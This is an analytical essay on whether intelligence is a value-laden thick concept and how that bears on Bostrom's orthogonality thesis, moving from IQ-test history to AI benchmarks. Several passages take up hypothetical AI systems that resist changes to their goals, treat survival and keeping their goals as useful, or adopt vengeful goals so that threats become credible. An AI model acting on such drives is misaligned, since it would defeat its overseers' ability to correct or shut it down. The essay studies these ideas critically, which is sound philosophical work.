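# Whether intelligence is a thick evaluative concept, and what follows for the orthogonality thesis

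## Intelligence, thick concepts and the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). If it is true, a machine could be far cleverer than any human and still have no goal except counting grains of sand. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI rely on the thesis because it implies that a clever enough machine would not necessarily be a decent one.

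One family of objections to the orthogonality thesis starts from the word "intelligence". Several philosophers and AI researchers hold that intelligence is a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates, as "courageous" and "cruel" do. If they are right, no definition or test of intelligence is free of values, and it is fair to ask whether anyone can separate intelligence from values, as the thesis seems to. The answer depends largely on what "free of values" means, and people in this debate have meant at least three different things by it.

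### Thick and thin concepts

Evaluative words differ in how much they describe. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Jane calls Max good, which praises him but tells her listener almost nothing else. Max calls Jane courageous, which praises her and also describes her as willing to face risk. Good, bad, right, wrong and ought are thin concepts, which evaluate but describe very little. Courageous, generous, cruel and selfish are thick concepts, which evaluate and describe more fully. The descriptive part of a thick concept limits what it can apply to, in a way that "wrong" is not limited. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that a bad act can count as selfish only if the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree.

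Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). His examples include courage, treachery, brutality, coward, lie and gratitude, notions which he thought "seem to express a union of fact and value". Such concepts are "world-guided". Whether someone acted as a coward depends on what the person did, speakers can get it wrong, and people who have learned the concept can agree about new cases. Thick concepts are also "action-guiding", because when one applies, somebody often has a reason to act, though other reasons may outweigh it. R. M. Hare had already drawn the distinction in 1952, between primarily and secondarily evaluative words.

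The line between thick and thin concepts is less sharp than the examples suggest. Moral theorists also work with well-being, consent and rights to privacy, which have plenty of empirical content, so Scanlon (2003), in *Thickness and Theory*, takes the difference in such content to be at most one of degree. He prefers to look for the difference in the evaluation. Right, wrong and duty carry very abstract ethical ideas, while betrayal and gratitude carry rich ones that reflect particular social worlds. This suggestion is useful for intelligence because the word clearly describes something, and the harder question is whether the people who use it have some evaluative point in grouping just these abilities together. Scanlon also warns that thickness is not a merit in itself, since concepts that presuppose racist views are thick too.

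Thick concepts also occur outside ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists open-minded and gullible among the epistemic ones, which concern knowledge and belief. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) use "open-minded" as a model for intelligence. Calling someone open-minded describes how that person tends to act across situations, and also praises them by appeal to standards for how people should form beliefs and when they should change their minds. Intelligence, they argue, is likewise "a term of praise" that also describes facts about people's abilities. They mean the gradable sense of the word, in which one person has more intelligence than another, and set aside the categorical sense used in asking whether there is intelligent life on other planets. This restriction does not weaken their case against the orthogonality thesis, which is about levels of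 intelligence and so needs the gradable sense too.

Still, calling intelligence thick leaves two disputes open. Some philosophers think evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning, while others think speakers merely tend to use the word to praise or blame. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term, a word can count as thick on either view. Philosophers also disagree about separability, the claim that a thick concept can be split into a purely descriptive part and an evaluative part.

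### What the thesis claims

In Bostrom's formulation, intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". This describes a graph whose two axes, intelligence and goals, are at right angles. Each point is a possible agent, and moving along one axis implies no movement along the other. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suggest thinking of chess computers, which differ in how well they play but all have the same goal. They also doubt that goals or intelligence fall along a single dimension. That seems right, but the thesis requires only that the two be independent, which they could be even if neither fits on a single axis.

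A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. A student may revise to pass an exam, and want to pass to become a doctor; the final goal, if the chain has one, is at the end. Instrumental rationality is skill at finding and carrying out effective means to a goal, whatever the goal is. Bostrom uses "intelligence" for something close to this, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". On these definitions, the orthogonality thesis is that an agent with any level of skill at achieving its goals could have almost any final goal.

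The "almost" covers some odd cases, none of which sets a moral limit on what an intelligent agent can want. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold complicated motivations. An agent may need a certain amount of processing power to have a goal at all, since the goal has to connect with how the agent makes decisions. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

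A more important limit is that the thesis concerns only logical possibility. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. The thesis also provides no estimate of which goals AI systems will have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people move from the modest claim about possibility to a stronger one, and so overstate the chance of hostile AI. This criticism is fair where people make that move, but it is not an objection to the 2012 wording of the thesis.

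The best-known illustration of the orthogonality thesis is older than the thesis itself. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Writers on AI now call it the paperclip maximizer. A well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing its goal system, and the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It acts without malice or errors of calculation, and is very good at pursuing a goal that hardly matters.

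According to Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Hibbard and other critics have replied that maximizing paperclips can hardly be a sign of intelligence, let alone superintelligence. This reply is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters for the rest of the debate. It could mean that a paperclip maximizer would be unable to do things that an intelligent agent can do, or only that it does not deserve the praise implied by calling it intelligent.

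Bostrom's early usage gave the critics some support. In 2003 he defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly everything, including social skills, scientific creativity and "general wisdom". Wisdom, as most people use the word, includes some sense of what is worth wanting, so the idea of a generally wise paperclip maximizer seems odd. But he already distinguished intellectual ability from motivation. He thought a superintelligence might surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, but that it would still be up to the designers to specify its original motivations. By 2012 his working definition no longer included wisdom, which removed most of the oddity.

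### Why it matters whether the thesis is true

A system's capability is what it would succeed at if it tried. Its alignment is the match between what it aims at and what its developers, or people in general, want it to aim at. If the orthogonality thesis is true, making a system more capable does not by itself make it aligned or good. Bostrom concludes that nobody can "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values that people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity, benevolent concern for others, or humility. He adds that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi is just as possible, and would probably be technically easier to build.

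Recent work makes the same point. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) presents the thesis as the claim that training a system that is very good at means-ends reasoning does not ensure that it will care about human welfare or have an intrinsic aversion to power. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) adds that most working definitions of artificial general intelligence specify only capability and leave goals open. It also says that if intelligence implied wisdom, the thesis would be false.

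That conditional is why a dispute about the word "intelligence" matters in practice. If rising intelligence brought good goals with it, developers could expect part of the work of alignment to happen without their effort, and the most capable systems would be the least worrying. If it does not, developers have to work on goals separately, and every gain in capability increases the harm that bad goals can do. Immanuel Kant made a similar point about people in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He argued that understanding, wit and judgment are good in some respects but can become extremely harmful when the will that uses them is not good, and that a villain's cold-bloodedness makes him far more dangerous.

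Some critics deny that the thesis fits the systems people build. Heylighen argues that large language models, which learn statistical patterns from human writing, absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the separation of intelligence from goals does not apply to them. Heylighen could be right about language models without refuting the 2012 thesis, because a claim about what one training method tends to produce does not rule out other possible agents. But the thesis would then be a poorer guide to the near future.

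### Why Bostrom avoided the word "rationality"

Bostrom himself touched on thick concepts when he presented the orthogonality thesis. He explains that he wrote of motivation and intelligence, rather than motivation and rationality, because some philosophers use "rationality" for a "normatively thicker" concept than the one he wanted.

Bostrom takes his example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a hedonist who cares about the quality of his future experiences, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures that will fall on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when planning ahead, he always chooses great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and asks the reader to grant only that the man need not be unintelligent,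 since he could still predict, plan and choose means impeccably. Similarly, even if there are objective moral facts, and even if anyone who fully grasped them would feel moved to act on them, an agent might have superb instrumental rationality and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

Bostrom made this choice because he wants the concept that best helps people predict what different kinds of systems would do, and a system can fail every test of prudence or morality and still exert enormous influence on the world. That is a sensible motive, but it does not quite settle whether intelligence is evaluative, because "thicker" is a comparative, and a concept less normative than rationality may still be normative to some extent. The concept he wanted is also not thin in the philosophers' sense, because thin concepts such as good are almost entirely evaluative, and he needed one with as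 little evaluation as possible. The everyday word he chose for it, "intelligence", is commonly used as a compliment.

### Three ways values might be in intelligence

The claim that intelligence is value-laden may be about praise, selection or goals. Critics and defenders of the orthogonality thesis often conflate these three versions, but evidence for one is frequently not evidence for another, so each needs its own test.

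The example of a brilliant poisoner helps to keep them apart. She knows her chemistry, studies her victim's habits for months, foresees what the coroner will look for, and escapes suspicion. Kant used a similar example in the *Groundwork* (also translated as *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*), where he compared the rules a physician follows to make a patient healthy with those a poisoner follows to ensure certain death. As means, the two sets of rules "are of equal value", since each achieves its purpose perfectly. He called such rules imperatives of skill, and skill does not depend on whether the end is good.

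"Values as praise" refers to the way that calling something intelligent commends it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li have this in mind when they speak of a term of praise. To call the poisoner brilliant is to admire her skill, perhaps grudgingly, and we can do so while being horrified at how she uses it. Most people would think her worse for being so good at poisoning. Because the admiration is for her skill, we can't infer from the compliment what she wants, and withholding it would not make her any less likely to succeed.

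With values in selection, the evaluation comes before anyone judges the poisoner, when people use their values to decide which abilities count as intelligence and how much weight each gets. They might count planning and chemistry, for example, but not a steady hand or the ability to hear when a guest is frightened. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that ethical values and interests play a central role in determining which abilities are relevant to intelligence, and that this is also why experts and cultures disagree about what the word covers. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) extend the point to artificial general intelligence, whose definitions, they find, reflect incompatible values. A different list of abilities would move the poisoner up or down the ranking without changing her or her plans.

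The people who draw up the list could, however, include moral perceptiveness, and she might then score badly. But that item would measure whether she can tell that murder is wrong, not whether she minds. To make her aims themselves count against her intelligence, they would have to add something like "chooses worthwhile ends", and they would then be making a different claim.

That claim, values in goals, is that having certain final goals, or being able to reach them by reflection, is part of being intelligent. On this view, the poisoner's purpose does bear on how intelligent she is. Müller and Cannon defend a version of it. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, which can also reflect on goals and revise them. They point out that a human being brought up to care only about counting sand could reconsider that goal, and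 they see no reason why a superintelligence with general intelligence could not. They also distinguish their argument from the more familiar complaint that the key terms are value-laden, which gives some support to treating praise and selection separately from goals.

The consequences for the orthogonality thesis depend on how strong the claim is. If intelligence requires only the ability to reconsider one's goals, the poisoner may have it, since she may have thought hard about whether to kill and gone ahead. If it requires that reflection end in decent goals, she is less intelligent than she looks, however well her plan works, and the orthogonality thesis is hard to defend for any agent that is intelligent in that sense. The second requirement is far more demanding, and the fact that people sometimes revise their goals does not establish it.

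## The view that intelligence is only skill at achieving goals

If intelligence is only skill at achieving goals, the poisoner's purpose has no bearing on how intelligent she is. Economists already think of rationality in roughly this way, as the philosopher John Danaher explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). Some philosophers would call a person irrational if his great desire were to count every blade of grass in the world. Economists ask only whether a person's desires form a consistent order and whether he acts on it, and the grass-counter can pass both tests. Bostrom also requires an intelligent agent to be good at getting what it wants, because a consistent person can still be bad at this. Being good at it presumably requires reasonably true beliefs about the world.

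Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, states the view most plainly. His *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) treats an intelligent agent as an efficient one, meaning that it can achieve its goals in varied situations, whatever goes on inside it. He informally defines a system as having a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if a system ends up making ice cream wherever it starts, ice cream is among its goals. Neither definition requires anyone to approve of the goal. People's tastes do enter his standard for a superhuman AI, which has to outdo the best humans at nearly everything, including art, where he relies on most people agreeing that its work is among the best. Even there, their tastes are used to judge how well the system performs rather than what its goals are.

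### Bostrom's argument and Hume

Bostrom's positive argument is that an agent can search intelligently for the best plan to achieve any goal. Suppose an agent predicts what each available action would lead to and ranks the results by its goal. If it predicts more accurately or searches through more plans, it will get more of what it ranks highly. The improvement does not have to change the ranking.

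Bostrom also gives a reason to distrust the feeling that a clever machine would want sensible things. Our sense of what intelligent beings want comes from human minds, which form a small cluster in the space of possible minds. Even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem vastly different to us, had nearly identical brains.

The rest of his case is mostly replies to objections. Danaher sets out the main objection in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012). According to this objection, the more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs. Accurate moral beliefs motivate an agent to act on them, and they forbid some goals, so a highly intelligent agent could not have just any final goal.

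According to the Humean theory of motivation, this argument fails because beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. A machine might believe that turning people into paperclips is wrong and do it anyway, because it has no desire to avoid doing wrong.

Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, and Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, the orthogonality thesis could still be true. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might be highly intelligent without acquiring them. It might also be possible to build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

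Danaher is more persuasive about the alien system than about moral beliefs. He doubts that other desires could always override moral beliefs, because he thinks a moral belief provides a decisive reason. But the thesis needs only a possible agent whose other desires override its moral beliefs, and people act against their consciences often enough to make that believable. Bostrom supports the alien case by supposing that someone could build the system to pursue any given final goal, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

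The strongest reply is that intelligence may not bring the relevant beliefs. Danaher at first found this puzzling, because skill at reasoning about means seems to include a capacity for accurate beliefs. By 2014 he thought it hard to defeat, since Bostrom needs to claim only that high intelligence may not bring true beliefs in every domain. A machine that had to outwit people would need to know what they think is wrong, because their moral opinions affect what they do. But it could know this without knowing which of those opinions are true, as a con man can. A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts to discover, could answer that nobody fully understands moral opinions without seeing which are true, but would need a separate argument for that claim.

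### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

A different objection is that some desires are too irrational for a highly intelligent agent to sustain. The example is Parfit's hedonist, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom replies that the man may be irrational without being unintelligent. Danaher calls this "a dubious definitional game". He suspects that if the example works, it is because anyone very good at prediction and planning would be unable to stay indifferent to that pain.

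The objection has some force. On Monday the man chooses agony on Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Wednesday. On Tuesday morning he desperately wants to reverse that choice, as he could have foreseen on Monday. His plans keep producing results he hates, which looks like bad planning. But he predicts everything correctly, and on Monday he picks the best means to what he cares about that day. Whether he plans badly depends on whether a good planner has to serve the wants he will have later, and Bostrom's definition does not settle that.

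Even if Danaher is right, this does little damage to the orthogonality thesis. He describes philosophers like Parfit as holding that high intelligence excludes "certain trivial or inconsistent desires", but the Tuesday case supports this only for inconsistent ones. A paperclip maximizer or a steady sadist wants the same thing every day, so the case doesn't show that high intelligence excludes their desires.

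Bostrom has an independent reason for his definition, which makes the charge of playing with definitions less serious. The instrumental notion helps to predict what powerful systems would do. He describes three ways of making such predictions. The first considers what goal the designers wanted the system to have and how competent they were. The second applies to copies of a human brain, which can be expected to inherit human motives. The third considers what would be useful for almost any goal. Staying in existence and keeping one's current goals are useful for most goals, and a more skilled agent is more likely to recognize this. The third method works without knowing the agent's final goal, so it needs a notion of intelligence that leaves the goal open. If "intelligent" already implied decent goals, nobody could use the word to predict what a capable system with bad goals would do.

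### From ideal agents to ones that could exist

Bostrom's thesis is about logical possibility, while Armstrong argues that highly capable agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he sets aside two kinds of goals for reasons that don't depend on whether the goals are worthwhile. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as a wish to be much less efficient, and it is hard to see how an agent with that goal would have become intelligent. Other goals are too complex to hold. If it takes five planets' worth of material to describe a goal, or twenty years to check what it is, the agent cannot function.

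Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes a reward signal. Any measurable goal can supply the signal if the agent is rewarded only for achieving it. AIXI would then do about as well as any agent could. But no computer can run AIXI, and even its computable versions need enormous resources. So Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like agent to design a smaller AI that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. This smaller AI would be the capable, physically possible agent he is looking for, and it would not matter that its designer could never exist.

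AIXI maximizes its reward, which is not quite the same as pursuing the goal. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Orthogonality Thesis* about one of AIXI's computable versions, whose goals can concern only its own sensory data and not, for instance, creating diamonds in the outside world. Armstrong avoids this problem with a different ideal agent, a computer outside the universe that forecasts the future and advises an obedient agent inside the universe.

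The other problem, which is harder to avoid, is that the imaginary designer would find the best physically possible agent for the goal, but that agent might not be very good. If some unknown law kept every real agent with that goal stupid, it would also limit what the designer could build. So the thought experiment does not prove the thesis, but it does show how much someone who denies it has to believe. Armstrong lists seven claims that follow from denying the thesis for a goal G. One is that a human society with a million years, huge resources and thorough knowledge of AI would fail to design an efficient agent with G. Another is that no evolutionary pressure could produce one. A third is that a rich and highly motivated society could not itself achieve G, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. He seems right about this, at least when G is making paperclips.

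He makes a weaker claim about AI that people could build, which is that his arguments make the thesis more likely but do not prove it. He reasons that if developers can build human-level AI at all, they could probably give it any goal that some human has had, including the goals of religious saints and serial killers. They could extend the range by copying how threats work. A gunman can make a captive put great effort into pushing buttons or solving equations without changing how intelligent the captive is. A programmer could build both roles into one system, with a simple part that measures progress towards G and a clever part that values its own survival and will be erased if progress stops. The system as a whole would work towards G, although a critic could fairly say that the clever part still has only one final goal, survival.

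Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superhuman AI, because the process that creates it might not be able to reach every goal. His best argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal G. The human-level AI would ask the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the best one for G, so together they would act as a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who thinks superintelligence requires good goals therefore has to think Oracles are impossible. That is awkward, because nearly everyone counts accurate prediction as part of intelligence, and it seems odd that a machine would need good goals to predict accurately.

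### Paperclips for money

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, treats the orthogonality thesis as a claim about the whole space of possible agent designs. He asks us to suppose that aliens offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty figuring out how to make a lot of them. We would keep eating, do any scientific research that helped, and look for a policy that would produce many paperclips. How many paperclips a policy would produce is a factual question, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask it without being paid.

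What Yudkowsky calls the weak form of the orthogonality thesis is that, for any achievable goal, the space of possible designs includes an agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, and that it has no difficulties beyond those of achieving the goal. The strong form would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and if this blind spot made it less intelligent. Yudkowsky wants the strong form to be a factual claim, not true by definition, so that critics know what kind of evidence would count against it.

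In both forms, the thesis is that for every goal there is some possible agent with that goal, not that every agent could take on every goal. A comment on *Orthogonality is Expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out this difference. The post itself describes the thesis as the much stronger claim that an AI's goals and its core intelligence "can be cleanly factored apart". If an agent's goal were so bound up with its knowledge and habits that no engineer could swap it for another, the agent would still be one of those that are possible under the thesis.

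### Possible, possible anywhere, and likely

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) also distinguish a weak form from a strong one, but they draw the distinction differently. Their weak form is that, for more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal, the two are compatible in some environments, while their strong form is that they are compatible in every environment. With the claim about likelihood included, at least five different claims are called the orthogonality thesis.

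| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility (Bostrom) | Almost any goal could in principle go with high intelligence | A contradiction between high intelligence and a wide range of goals |
| Physical possibility (Armstrong) | Such agents could exist in our universe | A law that keeps real agents with those goals from becoming capable |
| No added difficulty (Yudkowsky's strong form) | Such agents need no special defects | A handicap that comes from wanting the goal |
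| Any environment (Miller and colleagues' strong form) | The pairing is possible wherever the agent is | An environment that makes intelligent agents give up the goal |
| Likelihood | AI systems will often have goals at odds with ours | Evidence that training reliably produces good goals |

Miller and colleagues offer counterexamples only to their own strong form of the orthogonality thesis. In one, an AI would benefit if Alice played nice, so it promises her a reward for doing so. Alice foresees that the AI will have no reason to give her the reward once she has played nice, so she plays mean. The AI would do better by its original goal if it could visibly change itself to hate breaking promises. This works only if the AI cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its goals. An AI far more powerful than everything around it could keep its original goals, while one among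 many equally strong rivals might have to give up nearly all of them to survive.

This limits how freely goals and intelligence can vary, but it gives little reason to hope that intelligence brings good values. The AI changes its goals because the change is useful, and it adopts whatever goals influence its rivals. It could come to value honesty, but it could also come to want revenge even when taking it harms the AI itself, because that makes its threats believable.

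The more common complaint is that writers on AI risk defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, then rely on it as a claim about what is likely. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who criticizes Bostrom's wider argument in *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom* (2024), has called the thesis "trivial, false or meaningless/confused". On this criticism, the thesis is too weak to matter if it is about what is possible, and false if it is about what is likely.

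The charge that the thesis is trivial is easier to answer, because people have believed its opposite. *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* gives the example of the young Yudkowsky, who argued for building a superintelligence because it would work out the meaning of life and achieve it, but later changed his mind. Armstrong cites the researcher A. Kornai, who started from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. In a note on the online draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong wrote that the paper would succeed if it forced people who assume that a smart AI would find the right morality to argue for it, a modest aim that he achieves.

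Defenders reply that they argue for likelihood separately. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Yudkowsky, infers from orthogonality only that AIs are "not automatically nice", and lists the difficulty of giving them good goals as a further claim. But the essay also says that orthogonality, together with the claim that most goals make power and survival useful, implies that advanced AI "by default does things we regard as harmful". That does not follow without a premise about which goals developers' methods tend to produce. Bostrom leaves a similar gap when he asserts, without argument, that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to give an AI than human-like values. This may have seemed obvious when people imagined programmers writing goals by hand, but it is much less obvious for systems that learn from human writing. Heylighen calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because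 it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs. His objection concerns likelihood, so a proof of possibility would not answer it.

### Hearing the ordinary meaning

Readers still hear the usual meaning of "intelligence" when a writer stipulates a different one. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) reviews research on what people associate with the word. Laypeople link intelligence with being careful, creative and socially competent, and think intelligent people are less likely to be dishonest. Chinese concepts of intelligence also tend to include modesty. Muehlhauser and Helm attribute this partly to the affect heuristic, a habit of judging by feeling. People feel good about intelligence, so they expect other good things to come with it. Experts also make such inferences.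 The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may be more moral than we are, partly because criminality in humans is associated with lower IQ. To avoid these inferences, Muehlhauser and Helm write "machine superoptimizer" instead of "machine superintelligence".

Armstrong also thinks that "intelligence" has too many connotations and would prefer "efficiency", but he keeps the established word. In his example of how much the wording matters, it sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms designed by humans would accomplish the same task. He takes this to count against the first claim. But "algorithm" has connotations too. It suggests a narrow program that could not reflect on anything, so the second wording may be as slanted as the first.

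Bostrom would probably answer that readers can use whatever word they like. His claim is about what a system skilled at prediction and planning could do, and renaming the skill would not make the system less dangerous. Yudkowsky gives essentially the same answer to philosophers who want a thick definition of intelligence. A paperclip maximizer that can build Dyson spheres, structures that capture the energy of a star, can build them whether or not we call it intelligent.

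This is a good answer, but it also rules out some of the defenders' own evidence. Armstrong opens his paper with a list of great scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, as a hint that ethics does not depend much on intelligence. These men were intelligent in the ordinary sense, so if Hall cannot use the link between IQ and crime as evidence about machines, Armstrong cannot use Newton's vindictiveness either.

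## The view that intelligence is value-laden, from IQ tests to AI benchmarks

The best case for calling intelligence a thick concept comes from how psychologists and engineers choose what to test. A philosopher who asks what some possible agent could do can simply stipulate a meaning for "intelligence", but a psychologist who tests schoolchildren or an engineer who ranks AI models also has to decide which questions to put on the test and which to leave off.

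### Anderson's three conditions

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2002) made this case about IQ research in *Situated knowledge and the interplay of value judgments and evidence*. *Democratising Measurement*, by Alexandrova and Fabian, quotes in full her definition of a thick concept, which has three conditions. First, empirical facts guide the concept's use. Second, the concept licenses normative inferences, or conclusions about what someone ought to do. Third, interests and values determine what falls under the concept, so what unites the items is "the relation they bear to some common or analogous interests or values".

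Intelligence easily meets the condition about facts, since a child either repeats seven digits correctly or doesn't. It seems to meet the condition about inferences too, because schools have used test scores to decide which children get special classes. But a concept can meet both conditions without being evaluative in any interesting way. A patient's blood type is a matter of fact and guides a doctor's decisions, but stating it doesn't praise or criticize the patient. So Anderson's argument depends on the condition about interests and values.

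Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li report that a single IQ test may contain up to 15 different tasks, including vocabulary, visual puzzles, symbol search and repeating strings of digits. These tasks don't look much alike. Following Anderson, they attribute the grouping, and experts' disagreements about it, to people's values. But experts can disagree for other reasons. Biologists disagree about what counts as a species, for example, and nobody attributes that to their ethical values. Disagreement about intelligence supports Anderson only where it corresponds to differences in what people care about.

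In *Street Smarts*, the philosopher Devin Curry (2021) argues that calling someone intelligent often involves a value judgement. Curry accounts for the many varieties of intelligence in everyday talk by holding that intelligent people are comparatively good at intellectual problems that "an interpreter deems worth solving", where the interpreter is whoever is judging them. A fishing village might call a good navigator brilliant, while a university examiner would not ask about currents. On this account, the villagers judge that problems of navigation are worth solving. Their judgement is not about the navigator's own aims, which could be to trade or to raid.

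### Intelligence as a claim to rule

Stephen Cave (2020) argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* that people have used the concept of intelligence to justify ranking some groups above others. Aristotle argued that some people are born to rule and others to be ruled, and that reason distinguishes the rulers. He placed men above women, and people who work with their minds above those who work with their bodies. The idea became less influential under Christianity, which valued piety more, and returned in the seventeenth century, when European powers wanted a moral justification for conquest and slavery.

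Several founders of modern testing worked in this tradition. Francis Galton set out in 1869 to show that mental ability was hereditary, and he also coined the word "eugenics". Lewis Terman, whose 1916 revision of a French test became the Stanford-Binet, predicted that research would find "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". In an influential 1923 book, Carl Brigham ranked racial groups using results from the IQ tests that 1.75 million American army recruits had taken during the First World War. His work contributed to much stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless.

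This history is strong evidence that people treat intelligence as a kind of merit, since nobody would infer a right to rule from a bare ability to rotate shapes. It is weaker evidence about the concept itself, because racists have drawn the same conclusions from skull size, which is only a measurement. Cave takes no position on whether the science of general intelligence is sound, and he says its abuse does not discredit all of psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits.

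It also casts doubt on the modern habit of attributing civilization's achievements to intelligence. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Cave replies that for most of the last two thousand years people would probably have thought this false. In the eighteenth century, for example, they might have credited hard work and thrift.

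### Three places where values enter a test

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li go beyond the claim that intelligence is a term of praise and identify three points at which the designer of a test has to rely on values. All three occur both in IQ tests and in AI benchmarks, the sets of scored tasks that researchers use to compare models.

Values can enter an AI benchmark through the choice of tasks. SuperGLUE, a benchmark of general language understanding, averages a model's scores on eight language tasks. HELM, a later benchmark, also tests whether a model can detect toxic language, and its designers say they chose tasks for their importance to society. No benchmark can test everything, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that designers cannot choose tasks without asking which abilities they want to encourage.

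This is too strong as a description of what designers do. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li themselves cite Raji and colleagues' criticism that tasks in benchmarks like SuperGLUE are chosen largely for convenience. If designers include a task because the data were easy to get, its inclusion is little evidence of anyone's ideals. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li could answer that a careless choice can still do harm. That is true, but then the ethical issue lies in the effects of the choice rather than the reasons for it.

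*We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* proposes a stricter test, under which a choice about measurement is value-laden only if the evidence does not settle it and it has morally significant consequences. Choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit fails the test because it has no such consequences. Measuring global temperature with instruments, instead of asking people how warm they feel, has large consequences, but it also fails because the evidence settles the choice. Leaving toxic language out of a benchmark probably counts as value-laden by this test, but many smaller choices about tasks don't.

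Values also enter through construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Researchers can check validity in several ways, which can give different results. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the test. IQ scores predict health, school results and success at work, and psychologists mention these outcomes because people care about them. Machine-learning researchers often settle for internal validity, which they check by testing a model on examples drawn at random from the same collection as its training data. A model can pass that check on American English and still do badly on other kinds of English, and how much this matters depends on who will use the model.

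I find this the most convincing of the three arguments.

Suppose one IQ test is better at predicting exam results and another is better at predicting how well people manage on their own in old age. We cannot tell from the correlations which is the better test of intelligence.

The last point of entry is path dependence, the way a test affects what happens after it. A teacher who expects little of a child may discourage the child. If a school gives more to high scorers, they will later do better, which seems to confirm the test. Something similar can happen in AI. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, involve matching sequences. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li wonder how much this helped transformers, the design behind most language models, displace their rivals. Designs that score well attract funding, so neglected designs fall further behind and nobody learns how good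 they could have been.

This may well be true, but it shows little about the concept of intelligence. A benchmark for batteries would also steer money towards the batteries that scored well on it, and that would not make voltage a thick concept. Path dependence makes the choice of tasks matter more, but it does not make the tasks themselves evaluative.

### Spearman's g

The standard way to avoid these problems is to define intelligence statistically. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others that seemed unrelated. Scores on mental tests show the same pattern. Spearman's g is the factor that the tests share, and researchers estimate it from the scores alone.

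In the simplest version, a person's score on a test has two parts. One is the person's g multiplied by the test's loading, which measures how strongly the test depends on g. The other is specific to that test. If the scores are on a standard scale and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a memory test with a loading of 0.5 should therefore correlate at 0.4. Researchers find the loadings that best fit the correlations they observe, then use those loadings to estimate each person's g. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite an estimate that g accounts for nearly half the variation in IQ scores.

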